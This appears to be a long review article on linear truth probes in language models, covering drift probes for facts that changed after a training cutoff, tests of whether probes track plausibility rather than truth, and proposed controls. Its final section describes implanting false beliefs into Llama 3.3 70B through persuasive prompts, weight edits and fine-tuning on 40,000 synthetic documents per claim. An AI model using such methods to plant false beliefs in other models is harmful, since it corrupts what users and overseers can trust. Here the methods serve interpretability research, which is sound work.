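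| Llama-2 7B | September 2022 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2 9B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2 2B | June 2024 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The best layer also changed in five of the six models; in Gemma-2-9B, it moved from layer 10 to layer 33. The probes trained on all years had evidently relied at least partly on something else.

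The team found that the drift probe scores stale recalls higher than anachronisms, so it isn't simply reacting to the names of former holders. In both, the model names someone who used to hold the position, but in an anachronism the holder hasn't changed since the cutoff. In Llama-2, the average score before the sigmoid was +4.1 for stale recalls and −5.7 for anachronisms. The gap between the two averages was at least 4.2 in every model.

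Another probe separated stale recalls from confabulations with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. This result is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on news from after the cutoff. The model could have learned in training whether Tuchel ever coached Paris Saint-Germain. But some of the figures rest on very few cases. Qwen produced only 18 stale recalls, so a held-out fifth contains about four. The club's fame may also help the probe, because a model is more likely to recall a real former coach of PSG than of NK Lokomotiva.

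### Is change a direction of its own?

Elbadry and colleagues argue that whether a fact has changed is encoded along a direction in the activations that is nearly at right angles to the directions for correctness and uncertainty. This would explain why the other methods, which measure only those two properties, can't detect change. The team trained a probe for each of the three properties and compared the probes in five ways.

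The simplest comparison is the cosine of the angle between two probes' weight vectors,

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁·w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|),

which is 1 or −1 for vectors along the same line and 0 for vectors at right angles. All the values were at most 0.14 in size, and the median was 0.03. However, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two random vectors is about 1/√4096 = 0.016. Sturgeon and colleagues, who made the same kind of comparison between a truth probe and a direction for topics from past eras, warn that it can be misleading.

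The team also found that the probes' drift scores correlated weakly with their correctness scores (−0.02 to −0.12) and uncertainty scores (at most 0.20 in absolute value). But the labels "this fact has changed" and "this answer is correct" are themselves only weakly correlated, at about −0.08 to −0.24 depending on the model, by the paper's counts. When a model is wrong about nearly everything, knowing that a fact has changed does little to help predict whether the answer is right. The weak correlation between the scores may therefore come from the choice of questions more than from the geometry of the model.

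In the next two tests, the team deleted directions from the activations and trained the drift probe again. If u is a direction of length 1, then

h′ = h − (h·u)u

removes everything that h contains along u. Deleting one direction each for correctness and uncertainty changed the drift probe's AUROC by at most 0.001. Deleting ten correctness directions changed it by no more than 0.013, and deleting ten uncertainty directions by no more than 0.007.

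These tests don't seem very sensitive, so a small effect is weak evidence that two properties are unrelated. The paper treats correctness and uncertainty as related, and their scores correlate at −0.13 to −0.40. Yet when the team removed the directions for the other two properties and retrained a correctness or uncertainty probe, its AUROC never changed by more than 0.008. Even when the team removed ten directions, the largest effect between correctness and uncertainty was 0.020.

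The fifth test used differences between average activations instead of trained probes. This time, change overlapped with the other properties, with cosines of −0.15 to −0.45 for correctness and 0.09 to 0.60 for uncertainty. The team attributes this to features such as an unfamiliar name, which can shift all the averages at once, and argues that a trained probe learns to ignore them.

Together, the five tests make it unlikely that the drift probe only detects correctness. But they don't show that the model has a dedicated signal for expired facts, because a probe that detected whether a question is about sports would probably pass most of them too.

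### Facts that can change and facts that can't

A model could learn well before its cutoff that some kinds of fact change and others don't. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024), in *MULAN*, looked for this knowledge in six models with about 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA, Llama-2 and Falcon. Their dataset has 35 kinds of fact. Thirteen can change, such as a person's employer or a team's coach, and twelve have one permanent answer, such as a place of birth. The remaining ten have several permanent answers, such as a country's neighbors. The dataset includes these because changeable facts also appear in the training data with several answers, and a probe might detect only that there are several answers, not that the fact can change.

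The researchers trained a linear probe on three kinds of changeable fact (heads of government, head coaches and places of work) and three kinds of permanent fact, then tested it on other kinds. It separated changeable facts from those with one permanent answer with 85 to 89% accuracy, and from those with several permanent answers with 74 to 88% accuracy. A classifier that used only the words of the sentence templates reached 64% and 60% on the same two comparisons. The subjects' prominence doesn't explain the result either. In one group of similarly prominent subjects, the probe was 85 to 95% accurate, compared with 46% for a rule based on prominence alone.

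The baseline left out the names in the sentences. Including them might have improved it considerably, since "Rafael Nadal" suggests a coach more than a birthplace. Still, the experiment gives good reason to think that a model's activations carry information about whether a fact is of a kind that can change. Fierro and colleagues didn't test whether activations also carry information about whether a particular fact has changed.

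Another experiment tested whether models give up changeable facts more easily than permanent ones. For each fact that a model answered correctly and confidently, the prompt gave "Imagine that" followed by a false replacement, then the original sentence to complete. Llama-2 switched to the new answer for 73% of changeable facts and 57% of facts with one permanent answer. Falcon switched for 61% and 45%. The original LLaMA switched less often for changeable facts (59%) than for permanent ones (72%).

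If this held in general, a stored belief about an officeholder would be less firm than one about a birthplace, and a probe might show the difference. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result for Llama-2 and Falcon but not consistently for Google's Gemma 3. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma switched more often on changeable facts (47% against 38%), while the 1- and 12-billion-parameter versions showed practically no difference. On another dataset, DynamicQA, three of the four models tested switched less often on changeable facts. That dataset has its own problems, because it counts a fact as changeable if Wikipedia's editors altered it more than once, and more than half of its "temporal" facts have an edit count of just two. Dey and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on the dataset, the measure and the model's size.

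### Predicting change from the position and the year

All four kinds of fact in the drift study can change, so a probe for changeability wouldn't be enough. But they change at different rates. Sports teams often replace their coaches, while a company may keep the same owner for decades. A model can learn these rates from old text. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) defined a task of predicting how long a fact will remain true, and found that identifying short-lived facts helps models avoid outdated answers.

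Elbadry and colleagues don't test how far such rates could explain their results. A made-up example shows that it could be a long way. Suppose that half the questions are about coaches, and 50% of teams change their coach each year. The other half are about owners, and 5% of companies change hands each year. The questions are spread evenly over the four years after the cutoff. If r is the yearly rate, the share of facts that have changed after k years is

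1 − (1 − r)^k.

| Years since the cutoff | Coaches changed | Owners changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 4 | 94% | 19% |

A classifier given only the year in the question has an AUROC of 0.62 on these data. One that uses only whether the question is about a coach or an owner scores 0.83, and one that uses both scores 0.89. The real drift probes also average 0.89. The match is a coincidence because the rates are invented, but the example shows that a classifier can score high without any information about whether a particular team has replaced its coach.

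Restricting the questions to years after the cutoff stops the probe from using the contrast between 2015 and 2025, but the probe can still use the year, because a fact is more likely to have changed by 2026 than by 2023. The average AUROC fell by 0.07 under the restriction. The paper treats this drop as an upper limit on the year's contribution, but the contribution could be larger if the probe still uses the year on the remaining questions.

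The drift probe results in the table fit this explanation fairly well. Llama-2 has the earliest cutoff, which leaves up to four later years to tell apart, and its probe scored highest. The three models with June 2024 cutoffs have at most two such years, and their probes scored lowest. But those probes also had far fewer changed facts to learn from, about 260 each compared with more than 1,200 for Llama-2, which could produce the same pattern.

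Length of tenure is another possible clue. The probe reads the activations at the first token of the answer, so it has access to the start of the name and whatever the model recalls about that person. This information can make a departure predictable, as with Wolf's term limit. Scheduled elections, interim appointments and announced retirements would also help.

The model may also have seen some of the changes during training. The study gives each model a single cutoff date and doesn't measure where its knowledge of officeholders stops. In discussing contrast-consistent search, the paper suggests that the activations contain "partial evidence of the current answer". Any such evidence must come either from a prediction of the change or from training data that reported it.

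A baseline would help to sort this out. *How High Is 0.6?* proposes reading each probe score against a floor, meaning what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, meaning what all the available information could predict. The useful number is how much of the gap the probe covers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a floor of 0.89 and a ceiling of 1, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would cover 55% of the gap between them, and one with 0.85 would be below the floor. For changes after the cutoff, the ceiling must be below 1, because nothing in the training data could reveal a sudden resignation. The first version of the drift paper has no baseline based on the wording of the questions. It also doesn't report the AUROC for a single kind of position in a single year, which would remove the effects of differences in position and elapsed time.

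A probe that predicts which facts have probably changed would still be useful. A chat service could use it to trigger a web search instead of relying on the model's memory, and it wouldn't matter much whether the probe picked up on how often such facts change or on something deeper. But the activations would track the current state of the world only if the probe could detect that a particular fact had expired, not just that it was likely to have changed.

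### The same question in two models

Elbadry and colleagues' strongest evidence for a signal inside the model comes from comparing models with different cutoffs. For example, if a company got a new chair in 2023, the change came after Llama-2's cutoff but before Qwen's. The team gave both models the same question and scored each model's activations with its own drift probe. They then calculated how often the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher score.

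In 97.5 to 99.8% of cases across twelve pairs of models, only the model with the earlier cutoff scored on the "changed" side. The figure was 99.2% for Llama-2 and Qwen on 985 questions, and the same for Mistral and Llama-3.1 on 128 questions, although the cutoffs of that second pair are only three months apart. The opposite pattern, in which only the model with the later cutoff scored on the "changed" side, occurred in at most 0.2% of cases in the published pairs. Since the wording is identical, the team concludes that the difference must come from what each model knows.

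There is another difference between the two sides, which the paper doesn't discuss. Each probe learned from its own model's labels, and these already contain the cutoff. For the new chair of 2023, the correct label is "changed" for Llama-2 and "unchanged" for Qwen. Imagine replacing both probes with formulas that use nothing but the year in the question:

Llama-2 score = year − 2023,

Qwen score = year − 2025.

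For a question about 2024, Llama-2's score is +1 and the other model's is −1. For 2026, the scores are +3 and +1. Llama-2's score is always higher, so the comparison would give 100%, even though neither formula uses any information from a model. Real probes are more complicated, but their scores can reflect the difference between two cutoffs in the same way.

Many of the facts may also have been in the probes' training data. A held-out fifth of 3,511 questions is about 700, fewer than the 985 used for Llama-2 and Qwen, and 985 is close to the total number of questions on which the two models' labels differ. The paper doesn't mention training new probes for this test. Unless the team did so, the Llama-2 probe had probably already been trained on many of these questions with the label "changed".

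A simple control would be to train two classifiers on the wording of the questions alone, one with Llama-2's labels and one with Qwen's, and run the same comparison. If these classifiers also reached 98 or 99%, the test wouldn't be evidence about the models' knowledge. If they did much worse, the team's interpretation would look much stronger.

### What happens when the direction is pushed

To find out whether the models use such a signal, Elbadry and colleagues changed the activations while the models were answering. They computed the direction of the change by taking the average activations for stale recalls about heads of government and subtracting the average for correct answers about them, rather than using the drift probe's direction.

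Removing this direction changed none of Llama-2's 300 answers, 23 of Mistral's 258 (mostly confabulations), and 21 of Llama-3.1's 275. So the models can usually produce the same answer without it.

The team also added the direction to the activations, scaled to their average length, which is a very strong intervention. For stale recalls, this lowered the logit (the raw score that a model converts into a probability) of the model's original answer by 1.7 to 6.5 in five models. The current holder's logit rose by 4.0 in Gemma-2-9B, by 0.2 to 0.7 in three other models, and by a negligible 0.03 in Llama-2.

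Similar shifts occurred for correct answers in three of the five models and for confabulations in four, so the shift does not by itself show that the model knows who the current holder is and that the push brings out the name. The team concludes that the direction represents competition between possible holders rather than staleness. If so, a model that has learned several names for a position will have a stronger signal than one that has learned only one, whether or not anyone has since been replaced. Positions with many past holders also tend to change hands often, so competition may be another correlate of change.

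The paper reports that pushing in the opposite direction lowered the scores of both the old and the current holder. It doesn't report the effect of random pushes of the same size, or how the scores changed for people who never held the position. Without these comparisons, it's hard to tell whether the push favored the current holder in particular or just weakened the model's first choice.

### Models that have learned both names

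A model can, in principle, know that an answer is out of date when the change came before its cutoff and its training data contain both the old and the new officeholder's names. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, using 8,746 changes of officeholder between 2010 and 2024 in posts such as head of state, chief executive and coach. They used four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, none of them tuned on conversations.

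For each change, the researchers asked "Who is" the holder of the position, without a date, and compared the probabilities of the old and new names. They then repeated the question with a date from the new holder's term. To make sure the model had learned the new name, they kept only cases where it gave that name a reasonably high probability when the date was included. In 4 to 10% of these cases, depending on the model, it gave the old name a higher probability than the new one when the question had no date. This was most common for heads of state, at up to 24% in one model.

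Adding the date to the question produced the newer name in 61 to 81% of the conflicts. Copying activations at a single layer from the dated question into the undated one changed the preferred answer in 72 to 85%. Shifting the activations along the average difference between dated and undated questions recovered the newer name in 29 to 62%, compared with 18 to 31% for a random shift of the same size. A strong disturbance can therefore change an outdated answer even when its direction is random, which is why the missing comparison in the drift study matters.

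Hossain and colleagues also trained a linear probe to recognize these conflicts from the undated question. Its AUROC on positions it hadn't seen was between 0.47 and 0.66, close to guessing. That is much lower than the drift probe's 0.83 to 0.95, even though this time the model had learned about the change. The undated questions gave the probe no year to use, which fits the suspicion that the drift probe relies on the year. But this probe's task may also be harder, because it had to find cases where a model prefers an old name despite having learned the new one, while the drift probe only had to find facts that had changed.

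Such conflicts make it unclear what a truth probe should identify as the model's stored belief, because a model that answers "Angela Merkel" when asked for the German chancellor may also have stored a newer name. But they also make it possible to test whether the probe just copies the model's answer. If the probe gave the newer name a higher score while the model answered with the older one, it would pass this test. Changes from after the cutoff can't provide the test because the model wasn't trained on them.

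What a probe finds may also depend on the model's size. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, found that smaller models rarely detect a conflict between old and new information, while larger ones detect it but fail to act on their own judgments about whether the fact can change. A probe on a large model might therefore find a conflict that doesn't show in the model's answers.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared a truth probe's scores for the old and new holders of the same position. The closest evidence is a single example in the appendix of *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which describes a method for making a model more truthful by shifting its activations along directions found with probes. Asked for the current president of the United States, the model answered "George W." before the shift and "Bill Clinton", an even older answer,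 after it. A direction that tracked the current state of the world should have favored Joe Biden, but a single answer from a model of that time is too little evidence to test this. Asked who won the 2032 election, the same model named Donald Trump before the shift and declined to comment after it.

In their role-play experiments with outdated scientific claims, Sturgeon and colleagues test whether a difference in scores survives after they remove the direction that separates the topics of past eras from other topics. A test with officeholders could likewise remove the direction that separates old years from recent ones. The two cases differ, however, because a model learns about the luminiferous ether mostly from texts that call it a discarded theory, whereas Llama-2's training data described Tom Wolf as the sitting governor. A probe that follows stored belief should therefore give the ether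 a low score, but not Wolf's governorship.

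## Do probes follow how plausible a statement sounds?

A probe may score "The governor of Pennsylvania is Tom Wolf" highly because the model stored that fact, or because Wolf, a well-known Pennsylvania politician, sounds like someone who would hold the office. Ordinary test sets can't separate these explanations well, since most of their true statements are also the plausible ones.

Events after the training cutoff provide a clearer test because the model can't know their outcomes. A probe can do well only if the results were predictable, information about them leaked, or the test items are flawed, for example because true statements are worded differently from false ones.

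### How well a guesser can score

Suppose a test contains 200 statements about later events. Half have a 0.8 chance of being true, and half have a 0.2 chance. A calibrated guesser knows these chances but not the outcomes, and gives each statement its chance as a score. If the outcomes match the chances exactly, the statements divide like this:

| Score | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
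| 0.8 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 80 |

There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways to pair a true statement with a false one. The true statement has the higher score in 80 × 80 = 6,400 pairs. The scores tie in 80 × 20 + 20 × 80 = 3,200 pairs, which count half. The AUROC is therefore

(6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80.

A probe that follows plausibility could reach 0.80 in the same way, without any information about what happened.

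The result depends heavily on which events the experimenters pick. If a share e of the true statements were expected, and the same share of the false ones were unexpected, the guesser's AUROC is

e² + e(1 − e) = e.

If upsets are as common as expected results, the guesser's AUROC is 0.5. If every true statement had a 0.2 chance of being true and every false one had a 0.8 chance, the AUROC is 0, although the guesser is no worse at forecasting than before. An AUROC on post-cutoff events therefore means little unless we know how surprising the outcomes were.

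In the all-upset test, "true" and "plausible" are opposite labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) points out that a probe's AUROCs for two opposite labels add up to exactly 1. An AUROC of 0 for truth is therefore the same result as an AUROC of 1 for plausibility, and doesn't show that the model has lost or hidden anything. The paper's experiments used a different pair of labels, but the argument applies to any opposite pair. To separate truth from plausibility, researchers need surprising truths and believable falsehoods.

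### Three meanings of "plausible"

Discussions of truth probes tend to merge three properties that can come apart.

Text probability is the probability that a model gives to a particular string of words. Its logarithm is the sum over the tokens,

log P(statement) = Σ log pᵢ,

so it falls as a sentence gets longer or includes a rare name. Event likelihood is the chance that what the sentence describes really happens. A candidate with a long, unusual surname may be the clear favorite, in which case "she won" describes a likely event while the sentence with her full name is improbable text.

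Similarity to known text is how closely the wording resembles the training documents. "Governor of Pennsylvania Tom Wolf is" makes the same claim as the normal sentence, but in an order that few people would write. Researchers can measure similarity directly by counting how often the statement's word sequences occur in the training data. Since most developers don't publish those data, researchers often use perplexity instead. But perplexity is calculated from text probability, by averaging it over the tokens and taking the inverse, so in practice researchers often use the same numbers to estimate both text probability and similarity.

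A truth probe could follow any of the three, and a control for one may do nothing about the others.

### Directions for likely and unlikely events

Language models seem to represent how likely an event is separately from how probable the sentence is. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied four kinds of event. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, chilling it with fire is impossible, and chilling it with "yesterday" is inconceivable because the phrase makes no sense.

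They took matched sentences from two categories, recorded the activations at the final full stop, and averaged the differences:

v = average of (h₁ − h₂),

where h₁ comes from the more plausible sentence, for example, and h₂ from its partner. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along v. This is essentially how researchers build the simplest truth probes, with categories of event in place of true and false.

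Lepori and colleagues found the directions using sentences that occur about equally often in ordinary text, according to an estimate by the dataset's creators, so a direction couldn't rely on frequency alone. They then tested the directions on three other datasets. One included biologically impossible events, such as someone being born with two wings. Another had pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".

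In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions classified the pairs at least as well as sentence probability, and sometimes far better. Smaller models did worse, and sentence probability was better at separating probable events from inconceivable ones.

The directions also match human judgments. The team measured each sentence's position along three of them and fitted a simple model to predict how people had classified the sentence. They fitted another using sentence probability. The table shows some predictions for Google's Gemma-2-9B and the share of people who called each scenario possible.

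| Scenario | People who called it possible | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Going five days without sleep | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Going five years without sleep | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Sentence probability is nearly the same for a road and a cloud, while the directions come close to the human answers. The direction separating probable from improbable events also correlated strongly with people's ratings of how likely an event was, and less with their ratings of other qualities, such as grammar. The team has preliminary evidence that shifting activations along these directions changes what the models write, which suggests that the models use the information.

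So a truth probe could pick up event likelihood by accident, but this study doesn't address whether it does. Its categories are also much coarser than the difference between two candidates. In a close election, both results would count as probable, and even an upset is far more plausible than cleaning a cloud. One could find a finer direction by comparing favorites and outsiders in past elections, remove it from the activations, and measure how much a truth probe's scores change. The same check would help with invented facts that researchers train into a model, since some of those are more plausible than others.

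### Controls for text probability

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark worried that their probes might detect probable text rather than true statements. They built a dataset called "likely" from 10,000 nonfactual texts, each ending with either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable, according to LLaMA-13B. A probe trained on these texts learns to distinguish probable from improbable text without any truth labels.

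The probe trained on "likely" worked well on statements about Spanish vocabulary, where truth and the log probability from Llama-2's 70-billion-parameter version have a correlation of 0.95. Adding "not" to those statements changes the correlation to −0.89, and adding it to statements about the locations of cities changes the correlation from 0.85 to −0.63. This happens because models tend to continue text with associated words. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gave "France" the highest probability of any country. On datasets where text probability and truth are negatively correlated, the probe did worse than chance.

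There is good evidence that some truth probes use more than text probability. When Marks and Tegmark added negated statements about cities to the training data, the probes improved mainly on negated statements about a different subject, Spanish words. A probe that only follows text probability can't succeed on both the plain and the negated versions.

Some truth probes may still follow plausibility, though. A probe trained only on statements without negation can learn that "Paris" and "France" belong together, which is a useful sign of truth until someone adds "not". This may explain why the probes that Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt fell below chance on negated scientific facts.

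In the same work, shifting the 13-billion-parameter model's activations along the average difference between likely and unlikely text moved its verdicts on false statements 70% of the way to those on true ones, compared with 85% for the best truth direction. Marks and Tegmark couldn't fully explain why a direction that classifies truth so poorly has such a large effect. They suggest it may be because they measured the effect on plain Spanish statements, where probable and true nearly coincide. The effect also depends on the method used to find the direction, since one found from the same text by logistic regression, the standard method for fitting a linear probe, moved the verdicts only 5% of the way.

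Later work hasn't fully settled this question. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested truth directions on logically transformed statements and found consistent directions only in more capable models. It acknowledges that the probes probably capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) reused the "likely" dataset with Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on either ordinary activations or "centroids" (vectors that summarize how part of a network responds to small changes in its input), then tested them on true and false statements, where the centroid probes transferred better.

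Walker and colleagues take this as a sign that centroids capture the act of producing a true statement. But they trained the probes on likely and unlikely text, so the better transfer could also mean that likelihood and truth are more mixed up in the centroids. Results on negated statements would be the most informative, because text probability is misleading on them.

Even a perfect result on negated statements would not show whether a probe follows truth or event likelihood. If the favorite has an 80% chance of winning, "The favorite won" has an 80% chance of being true and "The favorite did not win" has a 20% chance. Adding "not" reverses event likelihood just as it reverses truth, so a probe that follows event likelihood passes the negation test. It would also do well on statements about cities, because nobody with general knowledge thinks it likely that Paris is in Japan. Ruling out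 event likelihood requires testing the probe on statements that are surprising but true.

### When the wording becomes unfamiliar

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when statements look less like training text. They altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, translation into French or Spanish, and the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They also negated statements and reversed the labels. The study covered ten models and four datasets.

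For each altered version, they trained and tested a probe on statements altered in the same way. A probe trained on clean sentences might fail on misspelled ones just because its training included none. When the training and test statements are altered in the same way, a drop in AUROC means that true and false statements have become harder to separate in the activations. They then compared the AUROC with the average perplexity of the altered statements.

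In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored at least 0.96 on the original version of the simplest dataset, but their scores fell as perplexity rose. The decline was even steeper for a second method, which asks the model whether each statement is true and reads the probabilities of "true" and "false". Other datasets and models showed the same trend, but its strength varied greatly. The slope was almost flat for Gemma 3 4B, at −0.07, and was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study. The decline was no gentler on questions that the model normally answered correctly.

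Translation hardly raised perplexity but reduced the AUROC more than the perplexity would suggest. Negation affected neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the neural-network probe. Haller and colleagues conclude that the failures on negated statements in earlier work came from the trained probes, not from missing information in the activations.

Using perplexity as a measure of similarity is risky, for the reason given earlier, but the team checked it by counting how often the statements' word sequences occurred in OLMo's public training data. The counts correlated strongly with perplexity and led to the same conclusions. However, subjects with more familiar text weren't reliably more robust. Statements about US history had low perplexity and degraded sharply, while those about electrical engineering started with higher perplexity and degraded less.

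The team concludes that models rely on superficial resemblance to their training data to determine whether a statement is true. A milder explanation may account for part of the result. A typo in "Tripoli" can break the name into unusual tokens, and the model may then fail to recognize the city. That would make its recall fragile, but it wouldn't mean that the model treats familiar wording as a sign of truth. The AUROC measures how well the probe separates true statements from false ones, not whether unfamiliar statements score lower overall, so it can't show whether the model does this.

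Statements about events after the training cutoff often contain new names and phrases. A probe may therefore separate true statements from false ones poorly because the wording is unfamiliar, even when the model has relevant knowledge. A result near 0.5 can then be mistaken for evidence that the model lacks that knowledge. Statements about earlier events with about the same perplexity would make a suitable comparison. If the probe separates those well, unfamiliar wording probably didn't cause the poor result.

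### GPT-4o-mini judges events after its cutoff

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing common persuasion tricks helps people and language models spot false claims. Part of the study, which didn't use probes, shows how a model can separate true from false claims about events it shouldn't know about.

The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with a training cutoff of October 2023. The researchers chose eight subjects that the model reported having no reliable knowledge of, including the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore in March 2024 and that year's World Economic Forum in Davos. They used GPT-4o to write 800 false claims about these subjects and prompted GPT-4o-mini to give the basis for its judgment of each claim. It reported having no reliable basis for 398 claims, using general knowledge for 370, and recognizing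 the pattern of a known conspiracy theory for nearly all the rest.

The share of claims with no reported basis varied widely by subject. It was 55 to 63% for the bridge, the Paris Olympics, the missile exchanges between Iran and Israel, and Project 2025, a plan for reorganizing the US government. It was 17% for Davos. Guo and colleagues note that conspiracy stories about the Davos forum are older than the cutoff. For example, even without any news from 2024, a model can reject a claim that the forum implants microchips in people. Whether a model can judge a claim about an event after its cutoff therefore depends on the claim as well as the event.

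For the main test, the researchers used 240 of the false claims and 40 true ones. GPT-4o-mini rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7 while playing various US adults. The AUROC was 0.68, or 0.60 when the researchers used only the 108 false claims for which the model had reported no basis.

They then gave the model a description of persuasion strategies common in misinformation, with a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. On the claims with no reported basis, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.78. The description contained nothing about the events, so a model can score 0.78 on later events without learning anything new about what happened. The improvement must have come from how the claims were written, how plausible their content was, or knowledge the model hadn't been using.

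The test items make it hard to say how much each of these contributed. A language model wrote all the false claims, while people compiled the true ones from news reports and official sources. The true claims are full of exact dates and figures, and the two groups may differ in style despite their similar lengths. The set also includes three true claims that GPT-4o-mini could have learned before its cutoff: that the Heritage Foundation founded Project 2025 in 2022, that Paul Dans directed it from that year, and that the policy guide it builds on first appeared in 1981. The researchers asked about the basis only for false claims, so this check couldn't catch these three.

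Self-reported ignorance was also a poor guide to the cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose training data run to January 2025, reported no basis for 105 of the same 240 false claims, almost as many as GPT-4o-mini. Guo and colleagues explain that nobody had published these invented claims, so a model may have no basis for judging one even if it knows about the event. An experimenter who used "no basis" to select unknown events would include some that the model knows well.

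### Matched upsets and expected results

Matched pairs of events could separate truth from event likelihood. For example, suppose forecasts gave the favorite an 80% chance in each of two elections, A and B, and the favorite won A but the outsider won B. Each election provides a true statement and a false one that differ only in the candidate's name. The table gives made-up totals, before the sigmoid, for two kinds of probe.

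| Statement | Correct label | Probe that follows the outcome | Probe that follows event likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The favorite won election A | true | 2 | 1 |
| The outsider won election A | false | −2 | −1 |
| The favorite won election B | false | −2 | 1 |
| The outsider won election B | true | 2 | −1 |

Let G be the favorite's total minus the outsider's total in the same election. Then

effect of truth = (G_A − G_B) / 2,

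effect of likelihood = (G_A + G_B) / 2.

The probe that follows the outcome has gaps of 4 and −4, so the effect of truth is 4 and the effect of likelihood is 0. The probe that follows likelihood has gaps of 2 and 2, so the effect of truth is 0 and the effect of likelihood is 2. A real probe might show both effects. For instance, if its gaps were 3 and 1, the effect of truth would be 1 and the effect of likelihood would be 2.

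For elections after the cutoff, the effect of truth should average about zero over many pairs, however good the model is at forecasting from the odds. If it doesn't, the experimenter should look for leaked results and flawed items. The model may also be using clues that the forecasters missed, which is less likely but hard to rule out.

The forecasts should date from around the training cutoff. Odds from the eve of an election reflect months of news that the model never saw, and the favorite by then may have been unknown when the training data ended. Deciding afterwards which results were surprising is even worse, because hindsight biases the judgment.

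Elections from before the cutoff are just as important, because a probe should show a large effect of truth on those. Sport has some extreme cases, such as Leicester City winning England's Premier League in 2016 after bookmakers had offered odds of 5,000 to 1 against it. If a probe gives "Leicester City won the Premier League in 2016" a high score, it isn't just following how likely such a win seemed beforehand. It could still be following text probability, because a model trained since then has read many articles about the win, which make that sentence probable text. Also testing the sentence with "did not win" helps to rule this out.

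Some further changes to the statements would help to isolate the other two kinds of plausibility:

| Change to the statement | Truth | Event likelihood | Text probability | Similarity to known text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "not" | reverses | reverses | may hardly change | may hardly change |
| Use an unusual word order | same | same | falls | falls |
| Name both candidates in a sentence before it | same | same | rises for both names | may hardly change |

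Naming both candidates earlier in the prompt makes a rare surname much easier to predict. If the outsider's score then rises to the favorite's level, the original gap probably came from the names rather than the candidates' chances. The test also needs enough elections where the favorite is the less famous candidate, because otherwise the more famous candidate would always be the more likely winner.

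Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on a truth probe. The negation experiments show that some probes don't just follow text probability, but the experiments can't show how a probe scores a surprising result that the model never learned about.

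## What happens to the probe when the model is taught the new fact?

Comparing favorites with outsiders, or old officeholders with new ones, requires different sentences, and even when these are carefully matched, one name will be more famous or one outcome more likely. A cleaner test keeps the sentence and changes the model. For example, Kansas voters rejected an amendment in August 2022 that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. An experimenter can train a model on documents in which the amendment passed, then compare the probe's scores for "the amendment passed" before and after training. The result of the vote hasn't changed, so a probe that tracks world truth should give the same score both times, while one that tracks the model's stored belief should change its classification from false to true.

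Let G be the probe's total for the implanted claim minus its total for the real one, both before the sigmoid. Then

effect of teaching = G(after) − G(before).

If G goes from −4 to 3, the effect is 7. Constant differences between the two sentences, such as how famous a candidate is, affect both values of G and largely cancel out.

This doesn't fully isolate belief, because training that changes a belief also makes the matching text more probable. The training can also change beliefs it shouldn't. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used truth probes on two small Llama models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs moved in the expected direction, but so did control beliefs that should have stayed the same. In the 8-billion-parameter model, control beliefs were more stable, but related beliefs didn't always update. A good test therefore also measures G for claims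 that don't appear in the training text.

### Implanting 24 claims

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Nine are absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and five are subtler technical falsehoods. Five are about events in 2022, before the model's training cutoff, and five are about events between December 8, 2024, and June 2025, after the model's release.

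For each claim, the team started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. In the Kansas description, the amendment passes by 52% to 48% because of high turnout in rural counties, and it immediately triggers a six-week abortion ban. The team then tried three ways to make the model believe each claim.

1. Prompting leaves the weights alone. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for the claim, and the team used the most effective one.
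2. Weight editing changes the association between a subject and an object in one layer, for example so that the right temperature for baking a cake becomes 450°F instead of 350°F. The team split each description into many one-sentence edits.
3. Synthetic document fine-tuning continues the model's training on invented documents. A language model lists suitable types, such as news articles and textbooks, thinks of specific documents of each type, then writes and revises them.

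The third method used 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, or about 20 million tokens in total. The team mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages and put a fixed tag at the start of each synthetic document. Without these measures, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

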